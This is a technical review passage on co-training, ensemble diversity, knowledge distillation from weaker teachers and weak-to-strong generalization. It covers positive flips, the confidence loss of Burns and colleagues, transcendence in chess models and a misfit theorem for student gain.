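Blum and Mitchell also proved that co-training can succeed from a very weak initial classifier under strong assumptions. Each source of information must be enough on its own to classify a page, and the two must be independent among pages with the same label. The link classifier's mistakes then look random to a learner that sees only the words on the page. Random mistakes average out over many examples, but systematic ones would teach the student a wrong rule.

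Suppose the teacher mislabels a share $\alpha$ of the course pages and a share $\beta$ of the other pages. If the student can learn from randomly mislabelled examples at all, it can do so whenever $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. The proof shows that

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \frac{c\,(q-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of pages that are course pages, $c$ is the share that the teacher labels as course pages, and $q$ is the share of those labels that are correct. The sum is below 1 whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. For example, if $p$ and $c$ are both 0.5 and $q$ is 0.6, then $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.4. With enough unlabelled pages, this teacher could train a student to almost any accuracy.

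Blum and Mitchell call their model an oversimplification, and two neural networks with similar training usually share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. But Wang and Zhou showed in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* that the learners don't need separate sources of information if they differ enough. Their later paper, *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017), calculates how large the difference must be when there are two possible labels. It estimates the useful information in a teacher's labels as the disagreement $d$ between the two models minus the teacher's error rate $e_T$.

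With two labels, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The teacher's errors consist of the questions that only the student gets right and the questions that both get wrong. Subtracting therefore leaves

$$d - e_T = \text{positive flips} - \text{shared errors}$$

If the 100 questions in the worked example had two options each, the estimate would be 26 − 20, or 6 percent, which is the same as 18 − 12. The estimate can't exceed the true share of positive flips. It requires labelled data only for the teacher's error rate, because measuring disagreement doesn't require true answers.

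Wang and Zhou prove an upper limit on the student's error rate after training. In the first round, this limit falls below the student's starting error rate $e_S$ only if the initial disagreement is greater than $e_T + e_S/2$. In the example, that threshold is 35 percent, so a disagreement of 26 percent is too low. If the models' errors were independent, they would disagree on 38 percent of questions, which is enough. A student that doesn't meet the condition may still improve, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

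As the classifiers in co-training label more examples for each other, they become more alike, until each is in effect training on its own labels. Wang and Zhou use this to explain why co-training stops improving accuracy after a number of rounds and can then reduce it.

### Diversity in ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, for example by majority vote. It can't improve on its members unless they make different mistakes, so many researchers considered this diversity the key to a good ensemble. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) tested ten measures, including disagreement, error correlation and a form of kappa.

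In simulated teams, all ten measures correlated strongly with the majority vote's improvement over the best member, with absolute rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. But the members of each team had nearly equal accuracy, and every pair within it was about equally dependent. The researchers then listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers could each be right on exactly 18 of 30 objects. In these teams, some pairs' errors could overlap more than others', and the correlation fell to 0.52 for eight of the ten measures.

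In one of these teams, the classifiers' errors were negatively correlated on average, which is usually a sign of high diversity. Yet the majority vote was right on only 17 objects, while each classifier alone was right on 18. On 13 objects, only one classifier was right and the other two outvoted it.

The relationship was weaker still on real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker produced 14,700 teams by dividing ten measurements of breast tumours among three classifiers in different ways. No measure correlated above 0.38 with the improvement from majority voting. Two measures correlated with it in the unexpected direction. One was the share of cases that both members of a pair got wrong, so teams with more shared errors tended to improve more. The researchers caution that the improvements were small and that each team had only three members.

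Shipp and Kuncheva likewise compared ten diversity measures on two datasets. Only two measures showed a reasonable correlation with any of the methods of combining answers, and both are already indirectly related to the ensemble's accuracy.

Unlike in voting, the student in distillation answers alone after training. But in both cases, a correct answer that only one model gives is useful only if there is some way to recognise it as correct. Wang and Zhou's estimate accounts for this by subtracting the teacher's errors, whereas most diversity measures treat the two models alike.

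### Positive flips between image classifiers

*Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023) measured positive flips in 466 teacher–student pairs drawn at random from a public library of image classifiers. The pairs covered 301 models of different designs, sizes and accuracies, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Teachers that were more accurate than their students had many positive flips, as expected. But even teachers up to 20 points less accurate were right on about 2 percent of images that their students got wrong. For networks with random weights, the figure was about 0.03 percent.

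The positive flips were concentrated in certain classes, especially when the teacher was weak. Roth and colleagues used a language model to compare the meanings of the class names. The classes with the most positive flips were on average nearly twice as similar to one another as ImageNet classes in general. The researchers call these groups the teacher's "areas of expertise".

These results show that almost any model gets some images right that another gets wrong, but they don't show that the second model can learn from the first. If a teacher is 20 points less accurate than its student and has positive flips on 2 percent of images, where only the teacher is right, then only the student is right on another 22 percent. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would lose eleven correct answers for each one it gained.

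### Why plain distillation often fails

Roth and colleagues tested transfer by pairing each of 20 trained students with each of 20 teachers, which gave 400 pairs. They trained on a tenth of ImageNet for 20 passes. They counted a transfer as successful if the student's accuracy rose at all.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 32.5% |
| Distillation plus true labels | Slightly above 40% |
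| Distillation with label smoothing | 54% |
| Distillation plus true labels, with averaging of old and new weights | 80% |
| Distillation with the data split between teacher and student | 92.5% |

Most research on distillation starts with an untrained student, which has no knowledge to lose. A trained student can forget what it already knew, because plain distillation trains it to match the teacher on every image, including those where only the student was right. Averaging the weights limits forgetting by slowing all changes to the student, but this also makes it harder for the student to learn from a teacher with narrow expertise or from a much stronger one.

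Splitting the data limits forgetting only where the student has more to lose than to gain. Before training, the researchers save a frozen copy of the student, $S_0$. For each image $x$ with true label $y$, they then choose which model's soft labels the student should match:

$$\text{target}(x) = \begin{cases} p_T(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if } p_T(y \mid x) > p_{S_0}(y \mid x) \\ p_{S_0}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

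The student learns from the teacher on examples where the teacher gives the correct class a higher probability, and from an earlier copy of itself on all other examples. Training minimises the KL divergence from these targets.

The success rate of 92.5 percent comes from this version of the rule, which needs the true labels. A second version needs none. It compares each model's confidence, meaning the probability of its top answer, and uses the teacher's soft labels if

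$$\max_k p_T(k \mid x) > \max_k p_{S_0}(k \mid x)$$

Roth and colleagues tested both versions on the full ImageNet dataset with eight students and four teachers. Plain distillation helped in 16 of the 32 pairs, and each version of the split helped in 31. The average change in accuracy was −0.03 points with plain distillation, +0.36 when the true labels decided the split and +0.44 when confidence did. The table shows four of the pairs, with each model's accuracy in brackets and the changes in percentage points:

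| Student | Teacher | Plain distillation | Split by true label | Split by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiT-B (82.4%) | VOLO-D2 (85.2%) | +1.42 | +0.86 | +1.59 |
| PiT-B (82.4%) | CoaT-lite-mini (79.1%) | −0.74 | +0.31 | +0.45 |
| ConvNeXt (84.6%) | VOLO-D2 (85.2%) | +0.41 | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| ConvNeXt (84.6%) | CoaT-lite-mini (79.1%) | −1.57 | +0.12 | +0.09 |

The split makes the most difference when the teacher is weaker than the student. With a stronger teacher, the split can hold the student back, as it did for PiT-B when the split was based on the true labels. But plain distillation, which doesn't use the split, can also lower a student's accuracy even when the teacher is stronger. CoaT-lite-mini was 0.9 points more accurate than PiT-XS, the smallest student, but plain distillation from it reduced PiT-XS's accuracy by 0.71 points.

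The gains were small compared with the number of positive flips. With the true-label split, the student that gained most on average improved by about 0.65 points. Its positive flips fell by 0.74 points, but it lost 0.08 points' worth of images that only it had classified correctly. In the 400-pair experiment, students were most likely to correct their mistakes in the classes where the teacher had the most positive flips, which suggests that at least part of the improvement came from the teacher's areas of expertise. Larger students also acquired a greater share of the available knowledge.

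A student can learn from several teachers in turn. One student gained 0.65 points from three teachers, compared with 0.26 from the best single teacher. Another, PiT-B, gained 1.04 points, compared with 0.86. Each additional teacher added less, because the student forgot more as it moved away from its original training.

### When confidence misleads

An ideal split would assign all the positive flips to the teacher and all the images that only the student gets right to the student. Roth and colleagues found that splitting by confidence assigned 72 percent of the positive flips to the teacher, but also 9 percent of the images that only the student got right.

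That error rate matters more when the teacher is weak. Suppose the same percentages held for the teacher that has positive flips on 2 percent of images, while only the student is right on another 22 percent. The student would then receive the teacher's correct labels on 1.4 percent of images and its wrong labels on 2.0 percent. The teachers in this check were much closer to their students in accuracy, so the check doesn't show how well the confidence rule works with such a weak teacher.

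Confidence is also comparable between models only if they are similarly calibrated. A teacher might give its top answer a probability of 0.95 on every image but be right on only 70 percent of them, while the student gives its top answer 0.85 and is right on 85 percent. The rule would assign every image to the teacher, so training would be plain distillation from the worse model. Changing either model's temperature also changes the split, even though the models' answers don't change.

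Co-training has the same weakness. Wang and Zhou note that one earlier proof assumes a classifier is never "confident but wrong". Without such a strong assumption, a teacher's most confident labels are not guaranteed to be more useful than its labels for randomly chosen examples. When both models are confidently wrong, either way of choosing labels reinforces the error.

### Knowledge or retraining noise?

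Two training runs of the same model also disagree on some questions, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary at random. Roth and colleagues' comparison with random networks rules out lucky guessing among 1,000 classes as the explanation for positive flips, but it doesn't show that a different model has more of them than a second run of the student would.

A retrained copy of the student is therefore a better baseline. It has the same design, training data and expected accuracy, so its positive flips show how much disagreement comes from chance variation in training. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a new run of the student gets question $x$ right, and $t(x)$ the same probability for the teacher. If the runs are independent, the expected shares of positive flips are:

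$$\text{from the teacher: } \overline{t(x)\,(1-s(x))} \qquad \text{from a retrained copy: } \overline{s(x)\,(1-s(x))}$$

The bars stand for averages over all questions. Suppose each run of the student has a 50 percent chance of being right on 8 percent of images, and always gives the same result on the rest. A retrained copy would then have positive flips on 2 percent of images, about as many as Roth and colleagues found for their weakest teachers.

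Comparing only the totals can hide real expertise, however. In the following invented example, the teacher is better than the student on 100 images of one kind and worse on the other 900:

| Images | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | Positive flips from the teacher | Positive flips from a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary images | 90% | 70% | 63 | 81 |
| 100 in the teacher's speciality | 30% | 60% | 42 | 21 |
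| All 1,000 | 84% | 69% | 105 | 102 |

The teacher has 63 positive flips on the ordinary images, although it is less reliable than the student on every one of these images. Overall, it has only slightly more positive flips than the copy, but in its speciality it has twice as many. The comparison should therefore be class by class.

The clustering that Roth and colleagues found is some evidence of real expertise, because chance would not favour particular classes unless they were harder. But related classes, such as similar breeds of dog, may be hard to tell apart, and results on them could vary more between runs, so noise would cluster there too. Retraining several copies of the student could help separate the two explanations. A question that the teacher gets right and every copy gets wrong is much more likely to reflect a lasting gap in the student's knowledge.

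Repeating all of a large language model's training usually takes too much compute. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less, but it leaves out any variation that comes from earlier training.

A gain after distillation also doesn't prove that the teacher had knowledge the student lacked. Lu and Liu's student improved after learning from a model that differed from it only in its random seed, perhaps because the teacher's soft labels averaged out some of the chance variation in the student's own training. To show that a different model's labels add something more, researchers would need to compare the resulting gain with the gain from labels produced by a copy of the student trained with another seed.

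### Evidence from language tasks

Complementary errors are also common in language tasks. In *Corroborative Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and identifying how two named things in a sentence are related. For each task, they used four models already trained for it, so the results don't directly cover general-purpose chatbots.

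Two of the models scored within 0.21 points of each other on CrossRE, a test of identifying relations. Yet the first model alone was right on 636 examples, and the second alone was right on 618. Choosing the better answer for each example would have scored 7.3 points higher than the better model. Across all six pairs of models, exactly one of the two models was right on an average of 11.8 percent of examples.

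Corroborative Learning uses these differences without training one model on the other's answers. Each model keeps its original scores for the possible answers and learns small corrections to them from true labels. A linear formula predicts those corrections from the other model's internal features. The researchers fit the formula on some groups of examples and test it on a group they left out. Training penalises corrections that the formula predicts badly, on the theory that these are more likely to be noise. After training, each model runs without the other.

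The method improved the student in 62 of 72 teacher–student combinations, by 0.43 points on average across the six tasks. Plain distillation raised the average by about 0.26 points under the same conditions. Training changed only a small added module, which may have limited the forgetting that Roth and colleagues observed.

To find out whether the other model's information mattered, the researchers compared several versions with a student that learned its corrections from true labels alone:

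| Features used to predict the corrections | Average gain over training alone |
|---|---|
| The other model's, matched to the wrong examples | +0.03 |
| The student's own | +0.14 |
| The other model's, with that model held fixed | +0.37 |
| The other model's, with both models learning together | +0.52 |

The gain almost disappeared when the features belonged to the wrong examples, so the penalty alone can't explain it. Some of the gain didn't require another model, since the student's own features produced about a quarter of it.

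On CrossRE, pairs of models also tended to improve more when always choosing the better of their two answers would have raised the score more (rank correlation 0.81). But this is based on only six pairs, and the correlation was −0.60 for another method that tries to preserve differences between models. The benefit a student gets from complementary errors therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the models.

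The experiments don't show whether the disagreement is only retraining noise. Some of the CrossRE models were the same model trained with different seeds, and the averages combine them with models of different designs. The comparison with mismatched examples doesn't distinguish a retrained copy of the student from a model of a different design either, because the copy would also supply features that belong to the right examples.

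## How can a student outperform the weaker model that labelled its data?

To outperform a weaker teacher, a student has to depart from the teacher's labels mostly where they are wrong, but it isn't told directly which ones are wrong. Burns and colleagues showed in December 2023 that large language models often outperform weaker teachers. Researchers have since tested three explanations: the student already has the knowledge it needs, the teacher's errors are too irregular to copy, or independent errors cancel out.

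### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used models that shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data but varied in pretraining compute by seven orders of magnitude. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Task | What the model predicts | Teacher's labels | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
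| 22 language benchmarks | One of two answers | Soft | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Hard | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two responses a person preferred | Soft | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

On the language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. Larger students recovered more of the gap on these benchmarks but less of it in chess. Some chess students with very weak teachers scored lower than the same model without fine-tuning, so their gain was negative regardless of their PGR.

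In chess, increasing the model size gradually between teacher and student helped. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes. The same method made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference data.

The poor result on preferences matters because developers use preference data to build reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during reinforcement learning. It suggests that, without new methods, human feedback may work badly on models more capable than the people giving it. Training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, partly remedied the problem, raising PGR by 10 to 20 points.

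The size of the gap between teacher and student also matters in image recognition. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) kept the student the same and weakened the teacher step by step, and PGR fell steadily.

### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards every label, including those that contradict its most confident answers. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

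$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p_T, p_S) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p_S, p_S)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to "yes" on a question with two answers. CE is the cross-entropy loss in a form that also works for soft labels, with target $q$ and prediction $p$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q, p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the teacher's soft label. The second pulls the student towards its own current answer, $\hat p_S$, which is 1 if $p_S$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The researchers reset the threshold for each batch so that $p_S$ exceeded it on exactly half the examples, because "yes" and "no" were about equally common in the data.

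The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0, so the student first learns from the teacher alone. Over the first fifth of training, $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two terms add up to a single cross-entropy with target $(1-\alpha)p_T + \alpha\hat p_S$. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the threshold, so $\hat p_S$ assigns it 1. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, which means answering "no". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its answer.

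The same arithmetic would also preserve a student's confident mistakes, so the method should help only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its teacher. The results fit this. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The balancing step is also practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which excludes most written responses.

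### How many errors does the student copy?

Burns and colleagues measured raw agreement between the teacher and the trained student on test questions. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. The two models must therefore have made some of the same errors, since they can only agree on a correct answer when the teacher is right.

Suppose a teacher is right on 70 of 100 two-answer questions, the trained student is right on 74, and they give the same answer on 80. They must both be right on 62 questions and both wrong on 18. The student has corrected 12 of the teacher's 30 errors and made 8 errors on questions the teacher got right.

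The student might have made some of those 18 shared errors without the teacher, since the two models often find the same questions hard. But the confidence loss lowered agreement mainly on questions the teacher got wrong, which suggests plain fine-tuning had caused part of the overlap. In a few cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, meaning that the student matched the true answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

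Larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller students did. When there are only two possible answers, a student that rejects a wrong label is right, so this partly restates the finding that larger students are more accurate. The result is still surprising because a larger network has more capacity to fit the labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models from limited data.

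Longer training can overcome that difficulty. On the preference data, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell. The fall began before the student had finished its first pass through the data, so it can't have come from memorising repeated examples. The student was probably learning the pattern of the teacher's errors.

On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment required true labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out examples gave a PGR 10 points lower.

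### Random and systematic errors

Whether a student copies an error depends partly on whether the errors follow a pattern it can learn. Suppose a teacher labels 100 negative film reviews, 80 plain and 20 sarcastic, and mislabels 20 of the 100 as positive. The student can tell plain reviews from sarcastic ones but treats reviews of the same kind alike. After training on many such labels, it gives each kind of review the label the teacher used most often for that kind.

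| Teacher's errors | Plain reviews labelled correctly | Sarcastic reviews labelled correctly | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Partly systematic | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Entirely systematic | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 80 |

When the errors are random, the correct label is still the most common one for both kinds of review, so the student gets everything right. In the second case, the student corrects eight errors on plain reviews but gets every sarcastic review wrong, including the eight that the teacher labelled correctly. In the third, it copies the teacher exactly.

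More data helps only with random errors. If each label independently has a 70 percent chance of being correct, the majority among five similar examples is right 84 percent of the time, and the majority among 25 is right 98 percent of the time. If the teacher always mislabels sarcastic reviews, training on more of them reinforces the same mistake in the student.

Pretraining could change the outcome. If it had already given the student a single concept of a negative review that covered both kinds, that concept would fit 80 percent of the labels in all three cases. Early in training, the student might apply the concept to every review and score 100 percent, before it learned to make an exception for sarcasm. That would produce the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed.

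The researchers also tested how error patterns affect the student on a set of science questions, using simple linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal features as teacher and student. The teacher could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every answer the teacher gave, and it barely improved on the teacher. When the researchers instead used equally accurate labels with errors placed at random, the student was far more accurate than those labels.

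In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student reproduced the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones, so its accuracy came close to the teacher's before they added the random errors.

### Bringing out what the student already knows

Burns and colleagues emphasised the elicitation explanation. If it is right, a student with too little pretraining should fail to beat its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points in pretraining. Each copy learned from a teacher with about 1 billion parameters to judge which of two responses was more helpful or less harmful.

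Copies of the student from early in pretraining did worse than their teacher. Later copies surpassed it, and after a while further pretraining made little difference. For Pythia, roughly the first 15 copies did worse than the teacher. The improvement must have come from pretraining, because the student's design stayed the same. This is good evidence that pretraining is necessary in this setting, but it doesn't show whether pretraining helped by giving the student knowledge of the task or better features in general.

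Yao and colleagues also found that the student did better when a linear classifier could more easily read the right answer from the copy's internal activations. On the harmlessness data, this explained about 90 percent of the variation among Pythia's copies. However, the students were themselves linear classifiers trained on those activations, so a close relationship was likely.

The same researchers prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that a student that starts from a random point fails to learn a hard concept even from true labels. A student that starts close enough to the truth improves until the teacher's systematic errors stop it. In their simulations, such students quickly outperformed the teacher but slowly drifted back towards its level if training continued.

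There is also evidence that fine-tuning on flawed labels can make correct answers easier to read from a model's activations. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on true labels to predict the answer from a model's final activations. These classifiers were 72 percent accurate on the original model and 78 percent accurate on the model after it was fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels. Fine-tuning the full model on true labels reached 82 percent. The classifier trained on the weakly taught student's activations was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the activations held more information about the truth than the answers showed.

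A student with the right knowledge still has to know what the task is. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that relies on the model's own judgements instead of outside labels. In one deliberately arbitrary test, the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. With this method, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than guessing, although it could surely recognise the word. Even inaccurate labels from a weak teacher could have helped it find the rule.

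### Learning from many weak players

Errors can also cancel when the labels come from many different sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human chess games. Each model's training data contained only games between players below a certain rating, and included neither the ratings nor the rules. Unlike the students in the weak-to-strong experiments, these models had no earlier training.

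| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating when it almost always plays its most probable move |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear improvement on the players |

A model that imitates $k$ players perfectly learns the average of their move probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$. If the model draws its moves at random from this average, its expected result is the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player contributes equally in every position.

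Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. If three players each find the best move 60 percent of the time and otherwise choose different bad ones, averaging their choices gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and each bad move much less. A model that always plays the most probable move is then always right. The proof also covers a single player who makes random mistakes, which is closer to weak-to-strong training, where one teacher labels many similar examples.

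For the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000, sampling at a temperature close to zero raised the chance of winning, as estimated by a chess program, by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched the program's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, where a weak player might make a serious blunder.

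The result for the 1500 model suggests a limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. The 1500 dataset's moves were less varied, but the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, and they didn't change it independently of the players' skill, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also stress that the models removed errors and showed no sign of finding ideas beyond those of human players.

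*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes averaging from two other ways a student can outperform the experts it learns from: selecting the right expert for each question, and generalising beyond what any of them could do.

### Would the results hold for more capable models?

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic about people supervising models more capable than themselves. The first is that the student had probably seen similar tasks in pretraining. Simple science questions, for example, are common on the internet. Superhuman abilities would not appear in human text in the same way and might be harder to bring out.

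A test of this used image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was 56.6 percent accurate. One student reached 64.2 percent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent with true labels, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 42 percent. Weak-to-strong training therefore doesn't depend on the student having already seen labelled examples of the task.

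*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* later tested models on predicting a blogger's gender from their writing, a task at which language models are much better than people. Prompting a model with weak human labels brought out only part of its ability. This supports the first concern, although prompting and fine-tuning may have different effects.

The second concern is that future models may predict human judgements very well, including the mistaken ones. The student could then easily learn what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. To test an extreme case, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every prompt, so that the student could match the label by copying it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

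Errors that are harder to copy can also cause problems. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses cases where an irrelevant feature, such as a demographic group, tends to occur with a particular label in the training data. It finds that weak-to-strong training can fail when the groups are unbalanced, and proposes a correction.

Methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy questions, have a related problem. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), every such method tested did worse when the data contained a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't solve the problem.

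### Newer models, reasoning and code

Preference judgements remain difficult for newer models. Wen and colleagues' AI agents found methods for chat preferences that worked well with small Qwen models. But when the researchers tried one of these methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to weak signals from the model's initial preferences, which the method used to correct the labels.

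In mathematics, the teacher can supply a written solution or only the final answer. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A student trained on the teacher's written solutions scored 75.2 percent, close to the 80.4 percent it reached with correct solutions. When trained on the teacher's answers alone, it scored 13.6 percent, which was worse than its teacher and below the 30.9 percent it reached with correct answers. Even a flawed solution can contain sound steps for the student to learn from, but a wrong answer alone gives it nothing useful.

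Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested how much correct answers matter. Their teachers were small models that had learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had not had this training. The table shows scores on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Student's training | Teacher's score | Student's score |
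|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.2% |
| All solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher | 59.0% | 71.2% |
| Only that teacher's solutions with wrong answers | 59.0% | 70.2% |
| Only that teacher's solutions with correct answers | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| All solutions from the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher | 32.2% | 52.0% |
| Only that teacher's solutions with correct answers | 32.2% | 69.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, without a teacher | – | 80.2% |

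The student gained ten points from training on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. It can't have learned the correct answers from them, so it probably learned a way of working through problems that let it use knowledge it already had. Consistent with this, the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which had reasoning training, produced a better student than a 32-billion-parameter model without it. The larger model's student scored 67.2 percent.

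But the teacher's solutions can also be too poor to help. Training on the smallest teacher's unfiltered solutions lowered the student's score by eight points, though the student still scored almost 20 points above that teacher. Keeping only solutions with correct answers raised the student's score instead, but this required the true answers. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a filter that predicts which of the teacher's labels are correct made weak labels about as useful as true ones on several kinds of task.

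Reinforcement learning can also use a weaker teacher's answers. In *SwS* (2025), a student improved further after training on problems whose reference answers came from a generally weaker model. *SwS* attributes this to filtering out problems on which the two models consistently disagreed.

*SWE-growth* (2026) extends the approach to agents that repair software. The student initially solved 195 of 688 tasks, and its teacher solved 192. After training on problems where the teacher had a verified advantage, the student solved 208, including 25 that both models had originally missed.

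The student can't have copied its solutions to those 25 tasks from the teacher, but solving them doesn't necessarily show a new ability. An agent's results vary between attempts, so the original student might have solved some of these tasks on a second try. The training also combined the teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning. To measure the weak teacher's contribution, researchers would need to compare this student with one trained with the same reinforcement learning but no teacher, and give both several attempts at each task.

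## What does theory say about the link between disagreement and gain?

Under certain conditions, a student model improves on its teacher by at least as much as the misfit, which is the disagreement between them that remains after training. If those conditions don't hold, the same misfit can accompany either an improvement or a loss.

In most of this theory, "gain" means the teacher's error minus the trained student's error, with error measured by loss instead of accuracy.

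### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* considers tasks in which a model predicts a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the teacher's label and $s$ the trained student's prediction, each as a function of the input. The notation $\|a-b\|^2$ stands for the average squared difference between two functions over all inputs. The teacher's error is then $\|g-f\|^2$, the student's error is $\|s-f\|^2$, and the misfit is $\|g-s\|^2$. The theorem relates the three:

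$$\|s-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|g-f\|^2 - \|g-s\|^2$$

The result linking disagreement to gain has three conditions. Training must find the function with the smallest misfit in the student's class, which is the set of functions the student can learn. The class must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. The class must also contain the true function, a condition known as realizability. The teacher can be any function. If developers train only the last layer of a network and freeze the rest, the student can learn any weighted sum of the network's features, and these sums form a convex class.

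The geometric proof treats functions as points in a space with many dimensions, and the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. The functions that the student's last layer can learn form a flat surface. The teacher usually lies off this surface because it uses different features. After training to minimise misfit, the student is the point on the surface nearest to the teacher, so the line from the teacher to the student meets the surface at a right angle. Since the truth also lies on the surface, the teacher, the student and the truth form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the result.

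Suppose the teacher's mistakes have a component of size 3 along the surface and one of size 4 at right angles to it. The teacher's error is 9 + 16 = 25. Training removes the second component, so the misfit is 16 and the student's error is 9.

If the convex class is curved or has edges, the proof needs another step. Expanding the square gives

$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-f\rangle$$

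where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the average product of two functions over all inputs. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative. To show this, move a small fraction $t$ of the way from the student to the truth. Convexity keeps the new function in the class, so its misfit can't be lower than the student's:

$$\|g-s\|^2 + 2t\,\langle g-s,\; s-f\rangle + t^2\|s-f\|^2 \;\ge\; \|g-s\|^2$$

If we subtract $\|g-s\|^2$, divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero, we get $\langle g-s, s-f\rangle \ge 0$. On a flat surface this term is zero, so the margin over the teacher equals the misfit. At the edge of a bounded class it can be positive, which makes the margin larger than the misfit.

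A large misfit doesn't imply a good student, as three invented teachers show:

| Teacher's mistakes along the surface | At right angles to it | Teacher's error | Misfit and margin | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 109 | 100 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 16 |

The second teacher is much worse than the first, but only in a direction that the student can't represent, so the misfit rises and the student stays the same. The third teacher is the most accurate but produces the worst student. Even when all the conditions hold, misfit gives only how much the student improves on the teacher. Calculating the student's error also requires the teacher's error, which can't be measured without true labels.

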